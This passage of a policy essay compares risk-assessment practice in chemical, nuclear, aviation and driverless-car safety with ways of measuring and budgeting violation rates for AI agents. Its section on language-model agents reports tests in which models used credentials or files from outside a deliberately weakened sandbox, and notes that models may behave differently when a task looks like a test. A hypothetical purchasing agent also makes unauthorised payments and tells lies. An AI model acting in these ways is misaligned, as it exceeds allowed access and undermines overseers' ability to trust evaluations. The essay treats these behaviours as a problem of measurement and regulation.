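Between 1998 and 2001, seven teams separately analysed the same real ammonia store, using the same documents and visiting the site. One team came from HSE, and the others from consultancies, universities and research institutes across Europe. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared their results.

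Six of the teams calculated probabilities, and for some accidents their answers differed by a factor of more than 10,000. One team expected the connection between a lorry and its unloading arm to fail about once in 270 years, and another about once in 6.7 million years. The teams had measured different lengths of pipe, included different causes of failure and used different databases, and some took different figures from the same database.

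They agreed much more about which accidents were more likely. Four of the six teams ranked a failure at the ship's unloading arm as the most likely, and all six ranked the rupture of a lorry's tank among the least likely. The seventh team counted the safety barriers that would have to fail, without considering how reliable each one was, instead of calculating probabilities. It ranked the same rupture among the most likely.

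The six teams also agreed that the plant was too dangerous for its surroundings. At a frequency of once in 100,000 years, their estimates of how many people an accident might affect ranged from 20 to 2,000. Still, all of them exceeded the limit of 10, because the organisers had invented an unusually dense population near the plant. With fewer people nearby, the verdict could have depended on which team the owner hired.

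Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) argue in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* that an estimate can show that a plant meets a limit only if the possible error is smaller than the gap between the estimate and the limit. They reviewed the evidence on quantified risk assessment and found exercises in which the teams' answers differed by up to a millionfold, so they rejected the claim that the method's totals are accurate enough to compare with a target. They still think the method probably helps engineers design safer systems, for example by showing which hazards to tackle first, but they found no study that tested whether it does so better than cheaper methods. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers, in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, also note that researchers have paid far too little attention to whether such analyses are valid, given how widely they are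 used.

A regulator can make analysts' estimates agree by prescribing the method. The Dutch government did this for its limit of 1 in a million by requiring analysts to use particular software and standard failure rates. Two consultants should then reach nearly the same figure for the same plant. This makes the limit enforceable in court, but both consultants could still be wrong by the same amount.

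### Predictions compared with accidents

Raju compared manufacturers' predictions of core damage, meaning serious damage to the fuel, with the record of commercial nuclear reactors. For three reactor designs, the manufacturers put the chance at between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1.4 million a year. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, and Raju counts eight core-damage accidents, roughly one in every 1,900 reactor-years. If even the highest of the three predictions had been right for all those reactors, about 0.01 accidents would have been expected.

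However, the manufacturers were predicting the safety of new designs, and the accidents happened in older ones. Raju allows for this by assuming that safety improved exponentially over time, and finds that the predictions still don't fit the accident record. That rules out steady progress as an explanation, but a new design could improve safety by more than the general trend.

US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff responded to such comparisons in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016). Published estimates of the risk, based on accidents worldwide, ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per reactor-year, depending on which reactors and accidents the researchers counted. The highest estimate treated the three meltdowns at Fukushima as independent events. A world average also doesn't account for differences between plants or the improvements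 operators made after each accident. Among American boiling-water reactors, the estimated risk varied about twentyfold.

These are good reasons not to apply the world average to a particular plant, but they don't show that the plant's own estimate is right. There is better evidence for the estimates of a plant's parts. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates used for individual components broadly matched operating experience, as did the estimated reliability of four of the five types of safety system that the Commission checked. This suggests that the larger errors come from estimating how failures combine and from leaving out accidents that nobody thought of. Siu and colleagues accept that analysts should re-examine their models if there is a large gap between predictions and accidents.

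### What a clean record can show

The purchasing agent can complete thousands of tasks in a test, so its owner can measure the violation rate directly. If the agent's true rate is p, the chance that it completes n test tasks without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. A rate above 3/n would therefore produce at least one violation in more than 95% of such tests, and statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound.

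| Rate to rule out | Clean tasks needed | Tasks needed if one violation occurs | Time for a clean test at 1,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | about 470 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 47,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | about 4.7 million | About 8 years |

The last row is out of reach for most companies, because developers now replace their models every few months and each new model needs a new test. Nuclear power has the same problem on a larger scale. Confirming a core-damage risk of 1 in 2 million a year, close to the prediction for one of Raju's three designs, would take about 6 million reactor-years without an accident. The world has about 440 reactors, so even if all of them had this design, the test would take more than 13,000 years.

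American aviation rules, as Koessler and colleagues note, require that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if an observer starts with no view about a program's failure rate and sees it run for t hours without failing, there is only an even chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. To be much more confident than that, the observer needs strong evidence from outside the test.

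They considered possible sources of that evidence, such as a careful development process or several versions of a program written by separate teams. Careful development produces better software, but nobody could say how much it lowered the failure rate at such extreme levels. Separate teams tend to make some of the same mistakes, so multiplying the failure rates of their programs would repeat General Electric's error.

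### When a test does not resemble use

The 3/n rule applies only if the test tasks are like those the agent will handle in use. Suppose the company tests its purchasing agent on 30,000 ordinary requests for stationery and finds no violations. It can conclude that the rate for such requests is probably below 1 in 10,000, but it has learned very little about what the agent does when a seller offers a large discount that expires in five minutes, or when a manager's reply is ambiguous.

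The tasks also have to be independent. If the company writes 300 test scenarios and runs each one 100 times, it has 30,000 results. But if the agent nearly always behaves the same way in a given scenario, those results contain little more information than 300 separate tasks would, and the upper bound is closer to 1 in 100.

Whoever checks the results may miss violations. If the checker catches only half of them, finding none in n tasks gives an upper bound of about 6/n on the violation rate. An unauthorised payment leaves a record that the company can compare with the manager's approvals, but finding a lie requires knowing what information the agent had when it wrote to the seller.

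Attackers pose a different problem because they don't choose their messages at random. An agent might resist 99,999 of 100,000 malicious messages, but an attacker who finds the one that works can send it to every agent of that type. The average over all possible messages is then a poor guide to how often attacks will succeed. Skilled testers can find such weaknesses by attacking the agent themselves, but their success rate depends on their skill and patience as well as on the agent.

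### Driverless cars

Driverless cars offer the best case for measuring a rate in use. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove their safety. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20%, the same cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

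Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since come close to driving the first of those distances. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

Waymo has driven far enough to judge its injury rate. At the national rate RAND used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about 208 injuries over 270 million miles. An 82% reduction would leave about 37, and chance could not plausibly explain a gap that large. For deaths, Waymo is still short of the required 275 million miles, and that figure assumes nobody dies. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another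 car. If that death counts against the fleet, even though Waymo did not cause it, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

Waymo compares its crashes with those that police recorded for human drivers in the same cities. It adjusts for where its cars drive and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Police never hear about some human crashes, so the comparison depends partly on an estimate of how many they miss. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the results cover several versions of its software. The benchmark is average drivers rather than the "careful and competent" drivers in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act.

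A crash rate also leaves out violations that don't hurt anyone. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted, so these incidents would not have changed its injury figures. A regulator that wanted to limit how often the cars entered closed roads would have to count those incidents separately.

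### Language-model agents

Anthropic has published violation rates for its agents, but they come from a test designed to provoke violations. Anthropic deliberately weakened the test's sandbox, a closed computing environment that should keep an agent away from everything else. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used passwords, other credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

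Mythos 5.2 would not necessarily break out in 3.1% of its normal tasks, because the rate in use also depends on how often it finds such an opening. If 1 in 1,000 tasks has an opening and the agent takes it 3.1% of the time, it will commit 31 violations per million tasks. If 1 in 10 tasks has one, it will commit 3,100 per million. The same model could therefore have very different violation rates for a customer with well-secured computers and one who leaves passwords in shared files.

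Even the 3.1% rate may not hold outside the test. An agent may be more or less likely to take real opportunities to break a rule than the ones Anthropic wrote, and real tasks may last longer. Models may also behave differently when a task looks like a test.

The test is much better for comparing models. Similarly, the teams at the ammonia store agreed on which accidents were more likely while disagreeing widely about their frequency. A fall from 39% to 3.1% in the same scenarios is strong evidence that Mythos 5.2 is less inclined to take such openings than Mythos 5, at least in tests. But Anthropic would need about 60,000 independent scenarios for each model to distinguish a rate of 3.1% from one of 3.3%.

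To measure the violation rate in use, the developer or deployer has to examine real tasks. The purchasing company could compare every payment with the manager's approvals and publish the number that did not match. If it found 20 unauthorised purchases in 1,000 tasks, the true rate would probably lie between about 1.2% and 3.1%. The company would not need to weaken any safeguard or guess how often the agent has a chance to commit a violation. But the result would apply only to that company's tasks and that version of the agent, and the company could count only violations that leave evidence.

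### Attempts to quantify the risk from AI

Researchers have begun to adapt the methods of nuclear safety to harms too rare to count. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, presents risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack. Each breaks an attack into steps, much as an event tree does, and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Experts judged how an AI model's score on tests of hacking skill would affect each quantity, and a computer simulation combined their answers into a range.

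This makes the assumptions visible, so a critic can dispute one step instead of the total. But it relies on experts' judgements instead of failure records. The ammonia store's analysts had decades of data on pipes and valves, and their estimates still differed by a factor of ten thousand, so there is little reason to expect estimates based mainly on judgement to be more accurate.

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked experts and skilled forecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models could match a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. That fivefold increase is useful to a government deciding whether safeguards deserve attention, but the estimate would be a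 poor basis for punishing a developer, because nobody can check whether the right figure was 1.5% or 0.15%.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) explains why the difficulty goes beyond a shortage of data. It reviews each stage of risk management, from setting its scope to reducing the risk, and sorts the unsolved problems into three types: questions on which scientists have not agreed, conflicts between AI companies' practices and established risk management, and failures to carry out what experts already agree on.

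The earliest stages matter most for estimating a rate. An analyst has to decide what the system is for and how people might misuse it before drawing an event tree. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, because what a general-purpose model can do depends on its instructions, tools and surrounding software. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The ammonia store had a fixed number of pipes and tanks, and all seven teams identified its most important hazards, whereas a general-purpose agent can acquire a new hazard whenever a customer connects it to another program.

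This is a reason to assess the purchasing agent separately from the model inside it. The company knows which websites the agent can visit and how much it can spend, so the company can list most of the ways an order could go wrong. The model's developer cannot make such a list for every customer.

### Which violations can bear a binding number

A binding number is practical now for violations that are frequent enough to count and leave a record an outsider can check, such as unauthorised purchases and driverless-car crashes that cause injury. The limits suggested earlier, based on ONR's scale, ran from 0.05 unauthorised orders per task for the cheapest goods to 0.0005 for the most expensive. Showing that an agent meets the first limit would take at least 60 tasks without an unauthorised order, and the second at least 6,000. A large company could complete that many in a week.

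A regulator would also have to decide how sure it needs to be. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and it checks 1,000 tasks. If it finds 38 violations or fewer, it can be 95% confident that the agent is within the limit. If it finds 63 or more, it can be just as confident that the agent is over. If it finds between 39 and 62, it can't be that confident either way, and the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the British approach, in which the employer has to show that it did enough, the agent would fail.

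This matters because reward-maximising agents tend to settle almost exactly on their limit. An agent with a true rate of 0.05 would pass such a test less than one time in 20, while one with a rate of 0.03 would pass about 94% of the time. A developer would therefore have to train its agent to a stricter limit than the legal one, and the regulator should account for that margin when setting the legal limit.

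Lies and leaks of personal data are harder cases because the violations are difficult to recognise. A rate of 1 in 10,000 can be tested, since 30,000 tasks would take the purchasing company a month. A binding number could work for false statements that a checker can compare with the agent's own records, such as an invented rival offer, but it would work badly for misleading hints. A strict limit tempts companies to collect little data, so the regulator's own staff would also need to check a random sample of conversations.

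No one can confirm or refute a catastrophe rate of 1 in a million a year in time for the answer to be useful. Koessler and colleagues would let such figures inform decisions without determining them, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses risk estimates alongside engineering judgement. ONR's draft lets inspectors concentrate on how much harm a plant could do when that hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain. Capability thresholds for AI are similar, because a company can apply them without estimating how likely the harm is.

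ONR takes a similar approach to software in safety systems, which can contain a design fault that no failure record would reveal. It asks for software written to recognised standards and for independent assessment of both the process and the result. If the operator still cannot show that one system is reliable enough, it may add another that works differently, so that each has to meet a less demanding target. The operator then has to show that the two do not share faults. For an AI agent, a fixed spending limit enforced by the bank is a better second safeguard than another language model, because a message could mislead both models but could not change the limit.

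Operators of the most hazardous plants must also prepare for the possibility that their risk analysis is wrong or incomplete. Under the draft, they may not exclude a severe accident from this part of the analysis just because they calculate that it is very rare. They have to work out how it would develop and which measures could stop it or limit the damage. A company whose agents can make large payments could likewise plan how to cut off their access and recover the money, even if no agent had misused a payment in 3 million tests.

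## How small budgets add up across many copies of an agent

How much harm a budget of 0.05 violations per task allows depends on how many tasks the agent carries out. Suppose 10,000 companies deploy the purchasing agent and each runs an average of 1,000 tasks a day. At 0.05 violations per task, those 10 million tasks produce 500,000 unauthorised orders a day. If each order costs a seller £40, sellers lose £20 million a day.

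Nearly all of these orders endanger nobody. But suppose one in 10 million leads to a death, perhaps because the agent reorders a medicine that a doctor has told the user to stop taking. With 182.5 million violations a year, about 18 people would die. Each of the 50 million users would face a risk of death of about 4 in 10 million a year, less than half of the 1 in a million that HSE calls broadly acceptable. An inspector who looked only at individual risk would normally take no action, though many people would object to a shopping agent that caused 18 deaths a year.

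HSE recognised in 2001 that society can find the total risk from an activity unacceptable even when the average risk to each person is low, and gave the reaction to a railway disaster as an example. But few people wanted to give up electricity in the home, even though HSE put deaths from it at 40 a year in 1992. Whether the total number of deaths caused by all copies of an agent is acceptable also depends on how much people gain from the agent and how cheaply its developer could prevent the deaths.

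The average of 4 in 10 million can hide a group at much higher risk. If all 18 deaths are among 5 million users who buy medicines, each of them has a risk of nearly 4 in a million, which is above HSE's line. A developer could also lower the average without saving anyone. If the same tasks came from 100 million users instead of 50 million, each user's risk would halve, but 18 people would still die. HSE noticed that an employer could similarly lower each worker's risk by regularly dismissing the workers near a hazard and hiring others. Its assessors guard against this by using an imaginary person who stays near the hazard for a fixed time. For the agent, they could imagine a user with a fixed number of tasks a year, whose risk would not fall when other people signed up.

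### Accidents that kill many people at once

IGEM (2015), the professional body for British gas engineers, describes societal risk as many people's exposure to the same event. Engineers usually show it on an FN curve, which plots how often accidents kill N or more people, for each N.

Suppose a chemical plant could have three kinds of accident: one that kills 5 people once in 1,000 years, one that kills 50 once in 20,000 years, and one that kills 200 once in 100,000 years. Adding up the frequencies, starting from the worst accident, gives the points on the plant's curve.

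| Deaths in one accident | How often the works has an accident this bad or worse | Most often that HSE's line allows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | Once in about 940 years | Once in 500 years |
| 50 or more | Once in about 16,700 years | Once in 5,000 years |
| 200 or more | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 20,000 years |

HSE's 2001 framework gives only the middle limit. It treats the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if accidents that kill 50 or more people are likely more than once in 5,000 years. *Confusion over Risk Criteria* (Nicholls and Smith, 2020) describes how later HSE guidance drew a line through that point. Along the line, the permitted frequency falls tenfold for each tenfold rise in deaths.

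The point comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where industrial plants were clustered close to a large population. HSE studied the danger, the owners made improvements, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. But the case could support different limits. A government advisory committee on the transport of dangerous substances had earlier used it to justify a limit of 500 deaths once in 5,000 years, which is ten times looser than this one.

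Nuclear sites have a stricter limit. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, including those who die of cancer years later, ONR's 2026 draft sets an upper boundary of 1 in 100,000 a year for each site and a lower boundary of 1 in 10 million. HSE's line would allow a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year for such an accident. HSE suggested in 1992 that society could reasonably ask for a lower risk from nuclear power because it has some choice about whether to use it. Society also has some choice about whether to use shopping agents.

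None of these limits would catch the agent's 18 deaths a year, because the deaths happen one at a time. Nicholls and Smith also use the expected number of deaths a year, which would catch them. For a whole facility, they treat 0.01 as intolerable and 0.0001 as broadly acceptable. The upper figure matches HSE's point, because 50 deaths once in 5,000 years averages 0.01 a year. Nicholls and Smith warn that when large groups are present, individual risk can look acceptable everywhere on a site while expected deaths are intolerable. The agent's 18 deaths a year are about 1,800 times the upper figure.

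That comparison treats all 10,000 companies as one facility. On its own, each company causes about 0.0018 deaths a year, or one death every 550 years, which is within the tolerable range. HSE's definition of a single industrial activity covers the plants that one company controls in one place, as well as a cross-country pipeline or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. Identical agents that one developer updates are arguably more like a pipeline than like 10,000 unrelated shops. However, HSE cautioned that its criterion might not suit very different dangers, such as burst dams or crowds in stadiums, so a regulator would need its own reasons for any limit on agents.

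### Whether large accidents deserve extra weight

HSE's line gives no extra weight to large accidents. An accident that kills 100 people may happen a tenth as often as one that kills 10, so the expected deaths are the same. The steeper Dutch guide values allow the larger accident only a hundredth as often. In effect, one accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 100 accidents that kill 10 each, although those would kill 1,000 people in total.

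HSE observed in 1992 that people take deaths in a single disaster more seriously than the same number of separate deaths. It thought this was partly because a disaster also causes disruption and fear, and makes people ask who was responsible for safety. These are real harms, but a regulator can count them separately without treating each death as worse.

Giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a government can afford only one of two safeguards. The first prevents ten separate deaths a year, and the second prevents an accident that would kill 100 people once in 20 years, an average of five deaths a year. If the government counts every death equally, it would choose the first. If it squares the number killed in each accident, as the Dutch values imply, the first scores 10 a year and the second scores 500, so it would choose the second, which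 saves half as many people.

Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued in 1984 that the number of deaths is a poor guide to an accident's importance, because people also react to what the accident reveals about future risk. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time but led to much stricter regulation across the industry. The argument applies well to AI agents. If an agent kills one person through a fault that every copy shares, the death is evidence of a risk in 10 million tasks a day, and the developer should treat it more seriously than a death caused by a fault in one company's settings.

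### Dividing a limit among separate hazards

An engineer designing one valve cannot use a limit for the whole site until somebody divides it. Nicholls and Smith find that analysts often compare the risk of a single accident with the limit for an entire facility. If a site has ten possible accidents and each just meets the limit, the total risk is ten times the limit. As a rule of thumb, Nicholls and Smith assume ten possible accidents of similar size and allow each a tenth of the limit, or 0.001 expected deaths a year. They accept that ten will be wrong for some sites.

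Radiation rules divide a total in a similar way. Three new sources at the recommended 0.3 mSv a year fit within the public's legal limit of 1 mSv, and a fourth would exceed it. According to ONR's *SAPs 2014*, a table of comments on an earlier edition of its principles, an operator must also keep its whole site within that limit. One comment proposed a further constraint on each site when several sites are close together. Without that constraint, three operators could each keep to 1 mSv while a neighbour received 3 mSv.

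Sellers are in the same position as that neighbour when several developers' agents buy from them. Suppose a regulator wants a small shop to receive no more than one unauthorised order a month. If five developers' agents use the shop equally, each developer's share is one order every five months. A developer that tested its agent against the full limit would make the mistake that Nicholls and Smith describe.

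### Bad days and yearly averages

Suppose a faulty update raises the agent's violation rate from 0.05 to 0.50 for one day, until the developer withdraws it. The agent places 5 million unauthorised orders that day, but its average for the year rises only to about 0.051. A yearly budget with a little slack would permit this.

HSE generally expects precautions to be in place at all times. If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, the machine needs one however briefly anybody uses it. ONR's draft accepts that a period of higher risk is sometimes necessary, for example to repair a fault, but the operator may not justify it only by its short duration. The operator should monitor the plant closely during the period and have a way to reverse the situation if something goes wrong. The operator also should not change how often it does a dangerous job merely to improve the yearly figure. ONR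 tells inspectors to be wary of operators who repeatedly extend the period because they have not finished the work.

A developer may likewise have to release a lightly tested update to close a security hole. Under rules like ONR's, the developer would need to check the violation rate hourly and be able to restore the old version. It could also limit the damage by using the update for only 1% of tasks at first. In the example, the fault would then cause 50,000 unauthorised orders on the first day instead of 5 million.

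### When copies fail together

A faulty update can reach every copy of an agent on the same day, whereas valves in different factories usually wear out at different times. Copies of one model can also make the same mistake when they read the same misleading web page or receive the same malicious message. Such shared failures do not change the average number of violations, but they make the total far less predictable.

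Let n be the number of tasks a day, p the chance of a violation in each, and ρ the correlation between any two tasks. If tasks are independent, ρ is 0, and if they always succeed or fail together, ρ is 1. The standard deviation of the daily total, which measures how far it typically strays from its average, is

√( n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ).

With 10 million independent tasks and a 0.05 chance of a violation on each (p), the standard deviation of the daily total is about 690, so the total will nearly always be between 498,000 and 502,000. If the correlation between tasks (ρ) is only 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 218,000, and the total could easily be below 300,000 on one day and above 700,000 on another. If ρ is 1, there are no violations on 19 days out of 20 and 10 million on the other. The average is 500,000 a day in every case, so all three agents count the same against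 a budget for expected violations. But 10 million mistaken orders in one day could exhaust the supply of a medicine, whereas 500,000 orders a day for all kinds of goods probably would not.

Nuclear analysts face a smaller version of this problem at sites with several reactors. Suppose an accident at either of two reactors would kill 60 people. An analyst who assessed each reactor separately would find no risk of reaching the threshold of 100 deaths, but an earthquake that damaged both could kill 120. A research report published by ONR estimates the deaths from such a double accident by adding the two reactors' results at each percentile, which assumes that the worst outcomes at both occur together.

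Nuclear analysts use records of past incidents to estimate how likely safety systems are to fail together. AI developers have much less history, and each new model makes some of it out of date. Companies could reduce the risk of systems failing together by using different models, as long as those models do not share the same faults.

### Why nobody holds the total

In 1988 HSE suggested a single limit for all of Britain's future reactors together. A programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable if it caused no more than one considerable accident in 10,000 years. By 1992 HSE had replaced this with a limit for each plant, partly because nobody knew how safe future designs would be, and partly because competing companies might propose reactors that the government would have to decide on one at a time. HSE still thought there "clearly is some maximum" to the number of reactors people could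 tolerate.

ONR's present limit also applies to each site separately. Ten sites at the upper boundary would together have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100 or more people, and 20 sites would have a 1 in 5,000 chance. HSE's advice on new buildings near hazardous plants had the same weakness. HSE had assessed over 5,000 proposals in 15 years, each of which added very little to the national risk, but it acknowledged that without control they would eventually add to it significantly.

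Assessing each company separately can also defeat the duty to reduce risk from AI agents. Suppose the developer could halve the agent's violations by spending £5 million on retraining. At £2 million per death prevented, this would be worth about £1,800 a year to the people any one company puts at risk. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, no company would have to pay for the retraining on its own. Across all 10,000 companies, it would prevent about nine deaths a year, worth £18 million, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test within months.

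The developer is better placed than a deployer to calculate the total across all copies, but it may not have the figures. It can count the tasks that run on its own computers, but it often cannot tell whether a manager approved a purchase. If companies run copies on their own machines, the developer may not know how many tasks there are. A deployer knows only about its own purchases.

Fingleton found a similar gap in Britain's nuclear defence and decommissioning programmes. Each operator has to reduce only the risks it controls, and nobody has a duty to reduce the total. A dockyard that delays its safety improvements, for example, may make submarines less safe at sea. Recommendation 9 of the Nuclear Regulatory Review would give each sector a "controlling mind" that considers all the risks together and divides them among operators. The Ministry of Defence would do this for warheads and submarines,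 and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority for old nuclear sites. Operators would keep their own legal duties.

In March 2026 the UK government promised to establish an "ultimate decision-maker for risk" in these sectors by the end of 2027.

This is the nearest precedent for managing the total risk from many copies of an agent, but it deals with an easier case. The Ministry of Defence runs the submarine programme and the Decommissioning Authority owns the old sites, so both can instruct the operators. Recommendation 9 does not extend to civil power stations, where competing companies may build reactors and where HSE gave up its limit for the whole programme. The market for AI agents looks more like civil nuclear power. A body that manages total risk may also accept more risk in one place to reduce it elsewhere, so the people who bear the extra risk would still need an individual limit to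 protect them.

### Sharing out a total among developers and deployers

Suppose a regulator decides that the agent's violations must fall from 500,000 a day to 100,000. It could allow each of the 10,000 companies ten a day. A company with 100 tasks a day could then break the rules in 10% of them, but one with 100,000 tasks in only 0.01%. Large companies would have a strong incentive to split into small ones.

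Sharing the total in proportion to use avoids this. Every company would get a budget of 0.01 violations per task, and newer training methods would let the regulator change that figure without waiting for a new model. But the regulator would have to keep changing it as use changed. If use doubled to 20 million tasks a day, the budget would need to fall to 0.005 violations per task to keep the same total.

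The committee on transporting dangerous substances multiplied Canvey Island's risk per tonne by the total tonnage of dangerous goods that passed through British ports, and called the result a "national scrutiny level". It could not decide whether a risk above that level would be intolerable. Because the level rose with the tonnage, the committee could use it to check whether the average tonne was as safe as one at Canvey, but not whether Britain was moving too many tonnes.

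A regulator could also let companies trade their shares. Suppose a stationery supplier and a pharmacy each commit 50 violations a day and must avoid 50 between them. Avoiding one costs the stationer £5 and the pharmacy £50. If each avoids 25, the total cost is £1,375 a day. If the pharmacy buys the stationer's share, the stationer avoids all 50 of its own and the total falls to £250. But the pharmacy then keeps its 50 violations, which are the ones most likely to kill somebody, so companies should trade only among violations of similar severity, and only within a limit on the risk to any one person.

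Whichever rule the regulator chooses, the developer should hold the total violation budget for all copies of its model. Only the developer can correct a fault that all the copies share, and it decides how quickly an update spreads. It could pass part of the budget on to deployers for the things they control, such as spending limits and which purchases need a manager's approval. For copies that companies run on their own machines, it could do this only if those companies agreed to report their violations.

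No developer can manage a limit that also covers its competitors' agents, so a limit across all developers would need a public body. That body would have to collect counts of tasks and violations from every developer and be able to cut their shares of the limit quickly after a day with many violations. It should also keep part of the limit in reserve. If it allocated all 100,000 allowed violations at the start, it would have to take some back from existing developers whenever a new one entered the market.

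## Could safety regulators' institutions do this work for AI?

A public body that cut a developer's share of violations would need some way to make the developer comply. Regulators of hazardous plants have developed institutions for this, with mixed results. In Britain there are six main parts:

- A dutyholder, the person or organisation that the law makes responsible for controlling the risk.
- A licence or other permission.
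- A safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a plant is safe enough for a stated use.
- Inspectors who know enough to question the argument.
- Power to stop the work.
- A duty to report accidents and near misses.

The form of permission depends on the hazard. A nuclear operator needs a site licence, and an offshore oil operator may not start production until HSE accepts its safety case. A large chemical works has to submit a similar document, and the authorities must stop it operating if its precautions are seriously deficient.

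### From the operator's claim to the regulator's decision

The factory that receives 20 deliveries of ammonia a year estimates one escape in 4,500 years. The estimate depends partly on a device that stops the driver from pulling away too soon. The factory expects this device to fail 1 time in 100. The factory's own engineers write the argument, and other colleagues check it.

The inspector cannot redo the whole analysis, so she picks the parts that matter most and asks for the device's test records. If they show that it fails 1 time in 10, the estimated escape rate rises from 11 per million deliveries to 20 per million, or about one escape every 2,500 years. The factory then has to improve the device or prove that doing so is not reasonably practicable.

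Once the inspector is satisfied, the factory turns the claim into an operating rule, for example that no lorry may unload unless the device passed a test in the past month. Anyone can check the test log, which is useful because a frequency of once in 4,500 years is too low to observe. If an inspector later finds a risk of serious injury, she can issue a prohibition notice that stops the work immediately. The notice normally stays in force while the company appeals. Offshore operators must review their safety cases at least every five years, and nuclear operators every ten.

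### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 the day shift on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift should have learned of this through the permit system but did not. When another pump failed, they started the one with the missing valve, and gas escaped and exploded. The disaster killed 167 people. Two neighbouring platforms fed the fire by continuing to pump oil into the shared pipeline.

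Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha explosion, found in 1990 that the government's inspections had been "superficial to the point of being of little use". An inspector had visited the platform only weeks before the explosion. The inspectors worked for the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production. Cullen recommended that the Health and Safety Executive take over, and that operators write safety cases. To write one, an operator has to work out what would happen if a gas pipeline broke, which it could fail to do while following every rule in a rulebook.

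The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. The new regulations followed in 1992, and existing platforms had until late 1995 to get their safety cases accepted. HSE's guidance included a numerical test for the refuge that each platform needed for its crew. Accidents should not make the refuge unusable more than about once in 1,000 years.

No accident on a British platform since 1988 has killed nearly as many people, but such disasters were rare before then too. Serious oil and gas leaks are more common and therefore more informative. Their number fell over the next two decades, but production also fell after 1999, and the industry changed in other ways. Between 2004 and 2007 HSE inspected about 100 installations and found poorly maintained safety equipment on many of them, even though it had accepted their safety cases. In 2011 Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, looked for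 studies comparing safety cases with other kinds of regulation and found little beyond opinion. The evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is therefore thin. The argument for separating the regulator from the department that promotes the industry depends much less on accident statistics.

### A safety case that became paperwork

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently written a safety case for the Nimrod, and the Ministry of Defence had paid another company, QinetiQ, for independent advice on it.

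The Nimrod Review (2009) concluded that careful work on the safety case would have revealed the fire hazard and prevented the crash. But the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a form to complete. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The review recommended shorter documents, written mainly by the people who would use them.

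Fingleton makes a similar complaint about British nuclear power, and recommends returning the safety case to its original purpose as a document for the operator's own use. The danger is greater for AI companies, because a language model can write hundreds of plausible pages in an afternoon. A regulator should therefore ask which operating rule follows from each claim. For example, if the purchasing company claims that its agent rarely misreads a manager's reply, the rule might forbid the agent from paying when the reply does not mention the price.

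### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do part of the work on its behalf. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but several FAA specialists did not know about the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

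A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had a conflict of interest. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived possible "undue pressure". Congress then gave the FAA more control over who does this work.

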